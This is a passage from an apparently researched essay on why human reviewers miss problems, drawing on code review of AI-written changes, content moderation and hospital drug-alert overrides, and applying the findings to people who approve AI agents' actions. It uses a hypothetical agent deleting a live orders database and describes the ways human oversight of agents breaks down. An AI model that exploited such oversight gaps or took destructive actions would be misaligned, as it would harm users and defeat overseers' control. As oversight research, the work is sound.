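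The number of changes tripled while the number of human reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the volume and review figures have roughly the same starting point, the number of changes that no person reviewed increased about ninefold.

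A harmful change that nobody reads is a perception failure as defined here, and instructions or checklists for reviewers can't prevent it. Most people who missed a silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had at least tried to check the program, whereas this company had the more basic problem of finding someone to check.

People did review the agents' work. AI-written changes were as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they attracted about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, but that time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone read for longer. *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, found that in open-source projects, changes made by people working with AI closed faster than other changes, most of them without an explicit review.

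### Do reviewers stop the defects they recognise?

The experiments on planted defects provide little evidence about whether reviewers stop defects from being merged, because the researchers counted a defect as found once the reviewer had described it in a comment. At work, the change's author might ignore the comment, or a manager in a hurry might merge the change anyway. Khojah and colleagues cite research on teams in which reviewers approve a change and trust its author to deal with their objections, without looking at it again. That saves time, but nobody may notice if the author misunderstands or forgets an objection.

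Some reviewers say nothing about a defect. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, three people said they had spotted the SQL injection on their first reading but reported it only after the warning, because they had not been confident that it was a problem. In the 2022 experiment, three uninstructed reviewers said that finding the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that a separate security assessment would take place. The first group was unsure of its judgement and the second may never have looked, so neither is a clear case of failing to intervene. Reviewers' beliefs about whose job it is to find a defect can evidently keep them from noticing it.

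Lack of time is a plausible reason why reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied approved more changes without commenting. The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of all changes that received a written comment in review fell from 39% to 21%. Some of the silent approvals may have come from reviewers who saw a minor fault and decided it wasn't worth another round of review, but the records can't show how many.

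A contributor's status may also affect how closely reviewers check a change. In *On Autopilot?*, AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is surprising, since one would expect reviewers to be most lenient with senior colleagues. The study does not establish why, but outsiders may submit simpler changes.

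Reviewers of open-source projects can reject agents' changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reports that 39% of closed agent-written pull requests were rejected. Some of these may have been unwanted or duplicates rather than faulty. The figure also doesn't show how many changes were merged over a reviewer's objection, which is needed to estimate how often an objection stops a change.

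### What can reverts reveal?

The decline in human review at the company apparently did little visible damage. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. If human reviewers had been stopping many obvious failures and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have made up a larger share of pull requests. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated reviewers may now catch what people used to catch, or people may never have caught many such failures.

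Reverts are a poor measure of subtler defects. A defect shows up as a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The gym's billing program that ignored refunds might overcharge members for months before one complained. A developer would then probably add the missing calculation, which the company would record as a bug fix rather than a revert.

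Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, while new features rose by a factor of 2.1. He and colleagues could not tell whether the added fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. As a partial check, they found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But a different developer may have made the repair, or the fault may have taken longer to appear.

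Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better. Most of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were made, but the rate divides them by this month's larger number of changes. And if fewer people read the code, fewer will come across old mistakes by accident. A flat revert rate therefore suggests that crashes and broken features haven't become more common, but passwords could still be accumulating unnoticed in a log file.

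None of these studies of agent-written changes planted defects, so they can't show which kinds get past human reviewers. Experiments on code written by people suggest that reviewers catch familiar flaws most easily. SQL injection, which appears in textbooks, was the easier flaw to find for both the developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment and the security specialists in Correia and colleagues' experiment.

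### Is approving a change like approving an action?

Code reviewers and people who answer an agent's permission prompts both have to predict what will happen from a written proposal, and both can overlook evidence far from where they start reading. In the ticket seller's case, the address `orders-main` was forty lines up in the trace, much as the discount bug was in the fifth file. A reminder to check which database a command will use might help the engineer for the same reason that the security instruction helped the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study.

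But an engineer approving an agent's actions has a harder task than a code reviewer in several respects. A code reviewer can take an afternoon, run the program and ask a colleague, while participants in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each permission request. The reviewer is usually not the author, so she has less to lose by refusing. She can also see every line that will change, whereas a permission prompt may omit a crucial fact. Miss rates in code review are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the miss rates in live approvals, although the engineer has less to read, because a command is much shorter than a diff.

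The largest difference is that a team can usually revert a merged change in minutes, and testing or a gradual release may expose the fault before it affects many customers. The engineer who approves the deletion of 212,000 orders may be unable to undo it. But a revert restores only the code. If the password-logging change had run for a week, reverting it would keep new passwords out of the log but leave the old ones there. If a change included a script that deleted a column of customer data, the team would need a backup to recover it, just as the engineer does.

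Code review may also be losing some of its advantages. Near the end of the period that He and colleagues studied, the company began to accept some changes with only an AI reviewer's approval.

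## Where do content moderators make mistakes?

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social media platform break its rules. They usually can't test their suspicions the way a code reviewer can run a program to check for a bug. They work through a queue of items that users or software have flagged, often spending only seconds or minutes on each. They compare the item with a written policy and choose an action, such as leaving it up, removing it, restricting it to adults or escalating it to a specialist.

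On Facebook, software orders the review queue by how severe a violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Some reviewers also have a tool that highlights slurs. On Wykop.pl, a Polish site, five moderators independently judge each item that users flag, and the majority decides, according to *BAN-PL* (2023).

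### Missed, misread or mishandled

A moderator can miss a violation because she never sees the part of the item that breaks the rules. A threat may come in the ninth minute of a ten-minute video, or a reply may be abusive only in light of a comment that her screen doesn't show. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes software that finds the suspect part of a video so that moderators don't have to watch the rest. This saves time, but if the software picks the wrong part, the moderator will probably miss the violation.

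Some posts never reach a moderator. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes about platforms' decisions, describes complaints from the Slovak association digiQ in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Most of the complaints were about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all.

A moderator can see everything relevant and still misinterpret a post, for example by taking a joke literally or not knowing that a word is an insult in one dialect and a greeting in another. Some users exploit this. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, mentions "algospeak", the coded language people use to get around moderation.

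Intervention fails when a moderator judges a post correctly but picks the wrong action, doesn't escalate the post or acts too late. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content in the first half of 2025, and a popular post can reach most of its audience in that time.

It is often hard to tell from the outcome which stage failed. In one case from Appeals Centre Europe, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only. The person or system that removed it may have overlooked the blurring, misread the rule, or understood both and still removed the photo instead of limiting it to adults.

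### How often do moderators agree?

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports these values for people labelling tweets:

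| What annotators had to decide | κ |
|---|---|
| Whether a tweet contains adult content | 0.71 |
| Whether hate speech is violent | 0.67 |
| Whether a tweet is hate speech (three-way choice) | 0.50 |
| Whether a tweet is a scam | 0.25 |

The figure for scams makes the annotators' agreement look worse than it was. They gave the same answer for more than 97% of tweets, but often disagreed about the few that at least one of them suspected were scams. If they agreed on exactly 97%, and would have agreed on 96% by chance because almost no tweets are scams, κ would be 0.01/0.04, or 0.25.

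Disagreement about posts on Bluesky, a social network, is also concentrated in certain rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators agreed on every post in a set of safe ones, and most of their disagreements about other posts were over rudeness, intolerance or threats. Three experienced moderators from Wykop.pl also disagreed when they relabelled 134 posts from another dataset, with a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.59. They couldn't see the surrounding conversation, which they can see in their daily work, so part of their disagreement may come from missing context rather than different readings of the rules.

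*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) partly separates these two explanations. Its researchers rechecked expert raters' labels on 500 comments. For hate speech, they agreed with 90% of the labels, disagreed with 2% and said that context was missing for the other 8%. Missing context was therefore a more common obstacle than disagreement, although the original raters may have had more context than the researchers.

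The researchers also thought that 8% of the comments labelled harmless might break a rule, while at most 2% of the labelled violations might be harmless. If raters labelled 500 comments as harmless and 500 as violations, these rates would mean about 40 missed violations and at most 10 false alarms. But the researchers were not trained raters, so some of these apparent errors may be their own.

Training can change moderators' decisions considerably. Meta's estimate of how common rule-breaking nudity was on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample used for the estimate. If the true rate stayed the same and the new labels are right, reviewers had been missing about a third of the violations. Because Meta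 changed training and process together, we can't tell whether reviewers now notice more or judge differently.

### What do successful complaints show?

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest large platforms' moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish figures on the outcomes. Since the Act began to apply, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission.

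*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that the share of complaints leading to a full or partial reversal in the second half of 2025 ranged from 69% on LinkedIn to 6% on X. These shares don't measure human error because, as the study points out, software made many of the original decisions and the platforms' reports don't show whether people or algorithms handled the complaints. X's figure is low because three quarters of complaints there never reached a decision, yet X uses successful appeals as its indicator of error for both automated and human moderation.

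Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 allow a rough comparison between rules that mostly software enforces and rules that mostly people enforce:

| Rule | Removals made automatically | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity | 94% | 55 |
| Fraud | 54% | 54 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

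Decisions about nudity are reversed more often than decisions about hateful conduct, even though annotators agree less about hate speech. This suggests that unclear rules are not the main cause of reversals. Automation is one plausible reason for the difference, because software can mistake a permitted nude for a forbidden one and a second look can quickly correct the mistake. The pattern is inconsistent, though, as the row for spam shows. A second reviewer may also uphold a wrong decision about hate speech by misreading the post in the same way as the first.

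Facebook removed about 683,000 posts under its rule on violence and incitement, received 120,000 complaints and restored 19,000 posts. That is 16 restorations per 100 complaints, but only about 3% of the posts removed. The true error rate could be higher than 3%, since some people whose posts Facebook wrongly removed will not have complained. It could also be lower, because Meta cautions that not every restoration corrects an error. A direct check in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) found that more than 90% of all removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, but it doesn't separate people's decisions from software's.

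### Harmful posts that stay up

Complaints are even less informative about misses. Someone whose post disappears usually knows about it and has a reason to object. If a moderator wrongly leaves up a scam, the scammer won't complain, and the victims may not yet know they were scammed. Members of a private group who enjoy racist jokes are unlikely to report them. For a miss to appear in the figures, somebody has to see the post, recognise the violation, report it, learn that the platform left it up, and contest that decision. HateAid found that incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and sometimes the lack of any complaints procedure made this nearly impossible for people affected by abuse.

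In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.9 million complaints about ordinary posts and comments that it had left up. It removed about 190,000 items as a result, or one for every ten complaints. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 55% of the decisions it reviewed to leave content up on Facebook, and with 63% across all the platforms it covers. The rate was 70% for posts reported as hate speech and 31% for misinformation. Campaign groups had selected many of the disputed posts, so these percentages don't measure how often moderators miss violations in an ordinary queue.

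An outside reviewer's judgement may also have no effect, because the centre's decisions are not binding. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 disputes in which the centre reviewed content that platforms had left up. It sided with the groups in 68% of them but knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried out its decision. It also reviewed 20 Instagram comments about a Champions League match and found against Meta in all 20 cases. The comments came from a batch that included many comparing Black footballers to monkeys, and several of the racist posts remained online. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the centre has epistemic access but little causal power.

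Rechecking a random sample of the posts that moderators decided to leave up would give a better estimate of how many violations they miss. The Act requires platforms to report something similar for their software, called recall, which is the share of violating items that it catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists a self-reported recall of 0.52 for Facebook, so its software misses about half of the violations, although 96% of the items it flags do break a rule. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, which suggests that platforms may not all calculate recall in the same way.

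### Why are rare violations easy to miss?

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images of everyday objects for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. WBUR (2011) reported an example that Wolfe based on laboratory experiments with X-rays of luggage. If 20 bags contain weapons, a typical searcher misses about four of them when there are 40 bags in total, and eight or nine when there are 1,000.

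When targets are rare, people make fewer false alarms but also fewer correct detections. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely reasons: people require more evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching sooner. Stopping early can keep a person from noticing a target, and requiring more evidence can make her dismiss something suspicious that she did notice.

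Some researchers have questioned how general the effect is. People could catch their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their previous answer, so some of the laboratory misses may have been hasty key presses. But haste doesn't seem to explain all of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither making people respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped them detect rare targets. The effect also appears in skilled work. Expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set.

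None of these people were moderating posts, and violations may not be rare in a moderator's queue. On Wykop.pl, about half of the content that users report breaks the rules. But a particular type of violation can still be very rare. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator who sees insults all day might similarly overlook an unfamiliar kind of recruitment message for a terrorist group.

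When violations are rare, moderators could miss those that are hard to find, but they could also flag acceptable posts if the rules don't make clear what counts as a violation. Cox compares the prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. If blatant hate speech became less common, moderators might start removing remarks that they would previously have considered merely rude.

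The prevalence effect is probably a bigger problem for an agent's reviewer than for a content moderator, because the actions she reviews are rarely harmful. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and only a few of those involve the wrong database, she may approve thousands of actions between one wrong-database mistake and the next.

### Do people correct an AI system's decisions?

Many moderators now judge items that software has already assessed, which is close to what a reviewer of an AI agent does. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a version of this task with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled texts for subjective qualities. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, which they could accept or change. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's.

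Because such labels have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show how many errors people corrected or introduced. But it does show that using their answers to evaluate the model can inflate its score. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher for some labels when measured against their answers than against those of unaided people. If moderators see the software's verdict first, a platform that counts how often they overrule it may similarly conclude that the software is much better than it is.

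*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested ordinary users reporting illegal posts, not professional moderators, on cases where the AI's advice was known to be right or wrong. Some used a design called evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the possible answers instead of a recommendation. They adopted fewer of the AI's errors and made fewer severe misclassifications. The design helped more when the AI's wrong answer was a near miss than when it was out of scope. But it slowed people down when the AI was right, and it did not necessarily improve their written justifications. The delay would matter to a moderator with a long queue, so the paper suggests using the design selectively.

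For some rules, it is unclear whether a moderator who overrules a model is correcting a mistake. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), language models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service 84% to 91% of the time on whether a post was rude. The service and the paper's two authors agreed with one another about as often, 83% to 92% of the time. If a moderator overruled such a model on one post in ten, she might be correcting its errors, adding her own, or using a different standard for rudeness.

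### Unclear rules and long traces

Reviewers of AI agents face this difficulty less often. An engineer can check whether `orders-main` is the live database. Moderators may disagree about whether a joke about migrants is hateful, and a second moderator's disagreement doesn't prove that the first made a mistake. Reviewers of agents do sometimes face questions of this kind, such as whether a request to arrange a trip permits the agent to phone the airport, but the harm in the worst cases is usually plain once somebody sees the evidence.

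Reviewers of AI agents have more trouble finding the evidence than content moderators do. A moderator can usually read a whole post in seconds, while an agent's trace can run to thousands of words. Long videos are the closest equivalent in moderation, but the moderator is still looking for something that visibly breaks a rule. The step that makes an agent's action dangerous may look like an ordinary line in a configuration file. Moderation data are therefore more useful for estimating how often people misjudge evidence under vague instructions than for estimating how often they overlook it in a long trace.

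## Why do clinicians override alerts?

When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital's computer system, software compares it with the patient's record and a database of rules. An alert appears if the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, resembles one the patient is allergic to, duplicates an existing prescription or exceeds the usual dose. Many alerts are pop-up windows that the doctor has to close before she can continue. She can usually cancel the order, change it or override the alert, which means going ahead despite it. Some systems prompt her for a reason when she overrides, and a few don't allow overrides for the most dangerous combinations.

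Like the reviewer of an AI agent, the doctor decides whether a questionable action goes ahead. Overriding a justified alert is a miss, and cancelling a sound prescription because of an unjustified alert is a false alarm. But here a person proposes the action and software flags a possible problem, whereas an agent's reviewer looks for problems in an action the software proposed. The prescription is usually the doctor's own, so she already thinks it is right, and she often has information about the patient that the software lacks. The engineer at the ticket company would be in a similar position if she typed the delete command herself and got a warning that `orders-main` was a live database.

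### How often do clinicians override alerts?

Override rates are high but vary a lot. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from hospitals and outpatient clinics and found average rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The studies covered different kinds of alerts, and only some hospitals had removed many of the unimportant ones.

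Two hospitals in Riyadh were near the top of this range. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,446,730 alerts there between June 2015 and December 2017. Prescribers overrode 95.2% of them. The wards had more than three alerts for every drug ordered. About 80% of all alerts were for duplicate drugs. Such an alert could appear when a doctor combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner.

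The software prompted prescribers for a reason after each override, but they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, the reason was "Physician Approved Override", which doesn't explain the decision. Prescribers typed their own entry 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

The measured override rate depends on how researchers count overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, checked patients' records at an emergency department in Seoul and found that many doctors removed a prescription after an alert, then entered the same one again within 48 hours. The computer log listed 182 alerts in the sample as accepted, but the researchers counted at least 155 of these as overrides. A log of an engineer's decisions about an AI agent could mislead in the same way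 if she pressed Deny, then let the agent run the same command an hour later.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

An override is often the right decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied alerts about drug interactions in 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant alerts, and prescribers overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and considered 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. Many of these inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. The inappropriate share might be lower among prescribers who override less.

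In the review by Poly and colleagues, the share of overrides that raters considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. The range is wide partly because patients and software differed, and partly because raters applied different standards. In Slight and colleagues' study of outpatients, raters considered 68% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. The review lists another outpatient study covering the same three years, led by one of Slight's co-authors, in which raters considered only 12% appropriate.

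To judge whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or doctors typically write criteria based on guidelines, then compare each override with the patient's record. Slight and colleagues first sorted overrides mainly by the pair of drugs involved, so a doctor with good reasons for prescribing a risky pair to a particular patient could still be judged wrong. Alsaidan and colleagues put more weight on the patient's circumstances. Raters within a study usually agree well, with a κ of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, but that may only mean they applied the same criteria consistently.

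In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 244 of 307 overrides (79%) appropriate. Alerts about newly recorded allergies had the worst results, with only 16 of 37 overrides judged appropriate, compared with 32 of 37 for duplicate-drug alerts. But even if only 5 in 37 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were wrong throughout the two hospitals, that would be about 450,000 mistakes in two and a half years. This estimate is very rough, and many of those mistakes probably did no harm.

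A good overall record can hide poor responses to real dangers, as it did in the emergency department in Seoul. Park and colleagues considered 92% of doctors' responses appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient's condition, and doctors responded wrongly to 15 of those 28. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had chosen types of alerts that doctors often overrode, and they agreed only weakly about which responses were appropriate (κ = 0.28), so the count of 15 wrong responses is uncertain.

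### Do clinicians read the alerts?

Most studies record only the final click, which is the same whether a doctor considered the alert carefully or never looked at it. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that clinicians who get too many alerts start overriding them out of habit, and that researchers who judge alerts by override rates wrongly assume clinicians read the alerts and decide they are irrelevant.

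How long an alert stays open is some evidence of whether anyone read it. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. Three seconds is long enough to recognise a familiar message but not to read an unfamiliar paragraph. Most of the pop-ups were about routine matters, such as a missing weight, and alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds. The researchers could not time drug-interaction alerts, so these figures may not apply to them.

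After the hospitals introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median time clinicians spent on it fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month. They may have stopped reading it properly, or they may have learned what it contained and needed less time.

Clinicians can respond to an alert quickly and still respond well. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes an alert about antibiotics for sinus infections that clinicians acknowledged in a median of 7 seconds. The share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% before the alert to 30% after it. Other changes could have contributed, but supportive care for the same patients, used as a comparison, hardly changed. Many clinicians evidently read enough in those few seconds to act on the alert.

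Eye tracking could show whether clinicians look at an alert before they dismiss it, but few studies have used it for prescribing alerts. Aufegger, Serou and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating users' experiences of electronic prescribing systems in relation to patient safety*, tracked the eyes of ten doctors in London as they prescribed penicillin for a test patient who was allergic to it. When the allergy warning appeared, the doctors' gaze moved between different parts of the screen, which suggests that they were comparing the warning with the patient's details. So doctors do look at an alert when they have one drug to prescribe and know that someone is recording their eyes, but they may not on a busy ward.

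Sometimes the person who sees the alert isn't the one making the decision. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011) followed 46 doctors in 14 hospital teams. Senior doctors largely decided what to prescribe but rarely used the computer. Junior doctors entered most of the orders, nearly always ignored the alerts and never mentioned them to anyone else on the round. The senior doctors failed to notice the warnings because the warnings never reached them.

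*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, from an English hospital, likewise found that prescribers were more likely to override alerts during ward rounds than at other times. A company could recreate this problem by sending an AI agent's permission prompts to a junior operator while a manager who never sees them decides what the agent should do.

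### Wrong reasons for overriding

The best evidence on where clinicians go wrong comes from an experiment reported in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues, 2010). Researchers observed 18 trainee doctors in Rotterdam as they entered prescriptions for six invented patients. The prescriptions could trigger 13 alerts. The trainees worked under time pressure, with noise and interruptions, and thought they were testing how easy the software was to use. Afterwards, the researchers asked them why they had handled each alert as they did.

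The trainees mishandled 63 of the 211 alerts that the researchers could assess. In a longer account of the experiment in a thesis, van der Sijs gives the errors for each alert. Some of the most informative were:

| Alert | Errors | Unnoticed or automatic | Wrong or misapplied rule | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril for a patient already taking furosemide | 15 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Overdose of valproic acid | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
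| Digoxin taken with an antacid | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Diclofenac with paroxetine | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Thousandfold overdose of digoxin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 13 alerts** | **63** | **8** | **40** | **15** |

Most of the 8 unnoticed or automatic errors were failures of perception. Three involved diclofenac, a painkiller that triggered two alerts in the same window. When a trainee dismissed the first, the second appeared in the same place. One trainee clicked again and "suddenly it was gone", with no way to bring it back.

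The other 55 errors look like failures of interpretation. One example involves the alert for captopril and furosemide. The two drugs are a standard combination for high blood pressure and heart failure, and doctors can usually ignore the warning. But starting captopril in a patient who already takes furosemide can make blood pressure fall dangerously, so the first dose should be lower. Fifteen of the 18 trainees got this wrong. Several said they would monitor the patient's blood pressure, and others kidney function or potassium, which would not have prevented the fall.

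The valproic acid errors, by contrast, came from following the alert. The prescribed dose was too high for the patient's nerve pain, but so was the maximum stated in the alert, which didn't apply to that condition. Five trainees noticed the warning and relied on that maximum, so their mistake would not show up in a count of overrides.

The 8 and 55 probably understate failures of perception. When the researchers could not tell whether a trainee had acted automatically or by a rule, they classified the action as rule-based. A trainee who clicked without thinking could also have invented a reason in the interview. Few trainees mentioned the recommended action, which was usually near the bottom of the alert. Some may have stopped reading when they recognised the drug names, which would be a failure of perception even though they knew that an alert had appeared.

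In 12 of the 63 errors, trainees took the correct action for the wrong reason, so these errors would not have harmed the patients. The same trainees might still have made a harmful choice for a slightly different patient.

The override reasons clinicians select in ordinary work are much weaker evidence than interviews. In Slight and colleagues' sample, prescribers said in 78 cases that the patient had already tolerated the combination, but the records did not adequately support this in 15 of them. In those 15 cases, the prescribers may have misjudged the patient's history or picked a convenient answer. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report that physicians at their hospital in Alabama, in informal conversations, described choosing a meaningless reason, such as the default, because they expected the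 alert to be false. The recorded reasons alone are therefore not enough to sort the 158 inappropriate overrides in primary care by stage.

### Did the promised monitoring happen?

Many overrides are safe only if the doctor follows through on a plan. For example, she may accept a risky drug combination because she plans to order a blood test or lower the dose. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason in Slight and colleagues' sample, given for 44% of overrides.

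The researchers checked the records to see whether prescribers had kept the promises they made in overrides that were otherwise considered appropriate. Prescribers who had promised to monitor the patient ordered the test in time in only 43 of 121 cases, although the deadlines ranged from three days to twelve weeks depending on the drug. Those who had promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. In total, prescribers failed to keep 92 of 156 promises. Adding these to the 158 inappropriate overrides gives 250 problems, and a study that assessed only the decision to override would have missed more than a third of them.

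If the prescriber understood the risk but forgot the test, this was a failure of intervention. If she chose "will monitor" just to close the window, she may not have read the alert, in which case the failure was one of perception. The records don't show which of these happened, or how many patients came to harm for lack of a test. Experience did not seem to help. The paper's percentages imply that staff physicians carried out their stated intention in about 47% of cases, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers.

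Clinicians may also leave the follow-up to somebody who doesn't know about it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some override reasons deferred to another party, although other users often can't see those reasons. In the Rotterdam experiment, some trainees assumed that nurses would make sure the patient took digoxin and the antacid at different times. The hospital had discussed giving nurses that job but had not formally done so.

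An engineer makes a similar promise when she approves a deletion intending to check the backup afterwards. Her approval would look the same in the log whether or not she checked.

### Repetition, workload and false alerts

Clinicians often blame alert fatigue for overrides, meaning that they respond less to alerts when they get too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much information to separate useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitisation, which is close to habituation, they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. Overload would be a reason to show fewer alerts, and desensitisation a reason to change how an old alert looks.

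The researchers tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. They had more data on reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, than on drug alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference.

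This is better evidence for overload than for the idea that busy people stop paying attention. But patients per year is a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't show whether a clinician was rushed when the alert appeared. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition. If a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the same reminder may appear at the patient's next visit.

Clinicians' acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance of drug alerts was too low to test for desensitisation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for a decline. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as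 physicians to accept a drug alert, but still accepted only about 0.9%.

Recent evidence suggests that clinicians have good reason to override many alerts. Masud and colleagues examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, while the rest involved related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. With an average of 11 alerts per patient, a prescriber could easily come to expect the next one to be false too.

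Prescribers overrode alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening almost as often as the others (98.5% compared with 98.9%). They may have judged that nearly all of the serious alerts were false too, but the same pattern would appear if they had stopped reading them.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians complained about alerts that came at the wrong moment or didn't fit their role, but one participant reported no fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts. A survey of fatigue alone could therefore miss clinicians who had given up on the alerts.

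Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress 52% to 70% of the allergy alerts because the patients had presumably tolerated the drug. That would remove a large source of false alarms, but a record that a patient received a drug doesn't show that they had no reaction to it.

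## What do records of agent incidents show?

In some of the best-known incidents with AI agents, nobody got a warning or a permission request before the harm occurred, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert has at least been shown one. Experiments seldom capture such failures because the researchers arrange for someone to review the agent's actions, so the main evidence comes from public incident records.

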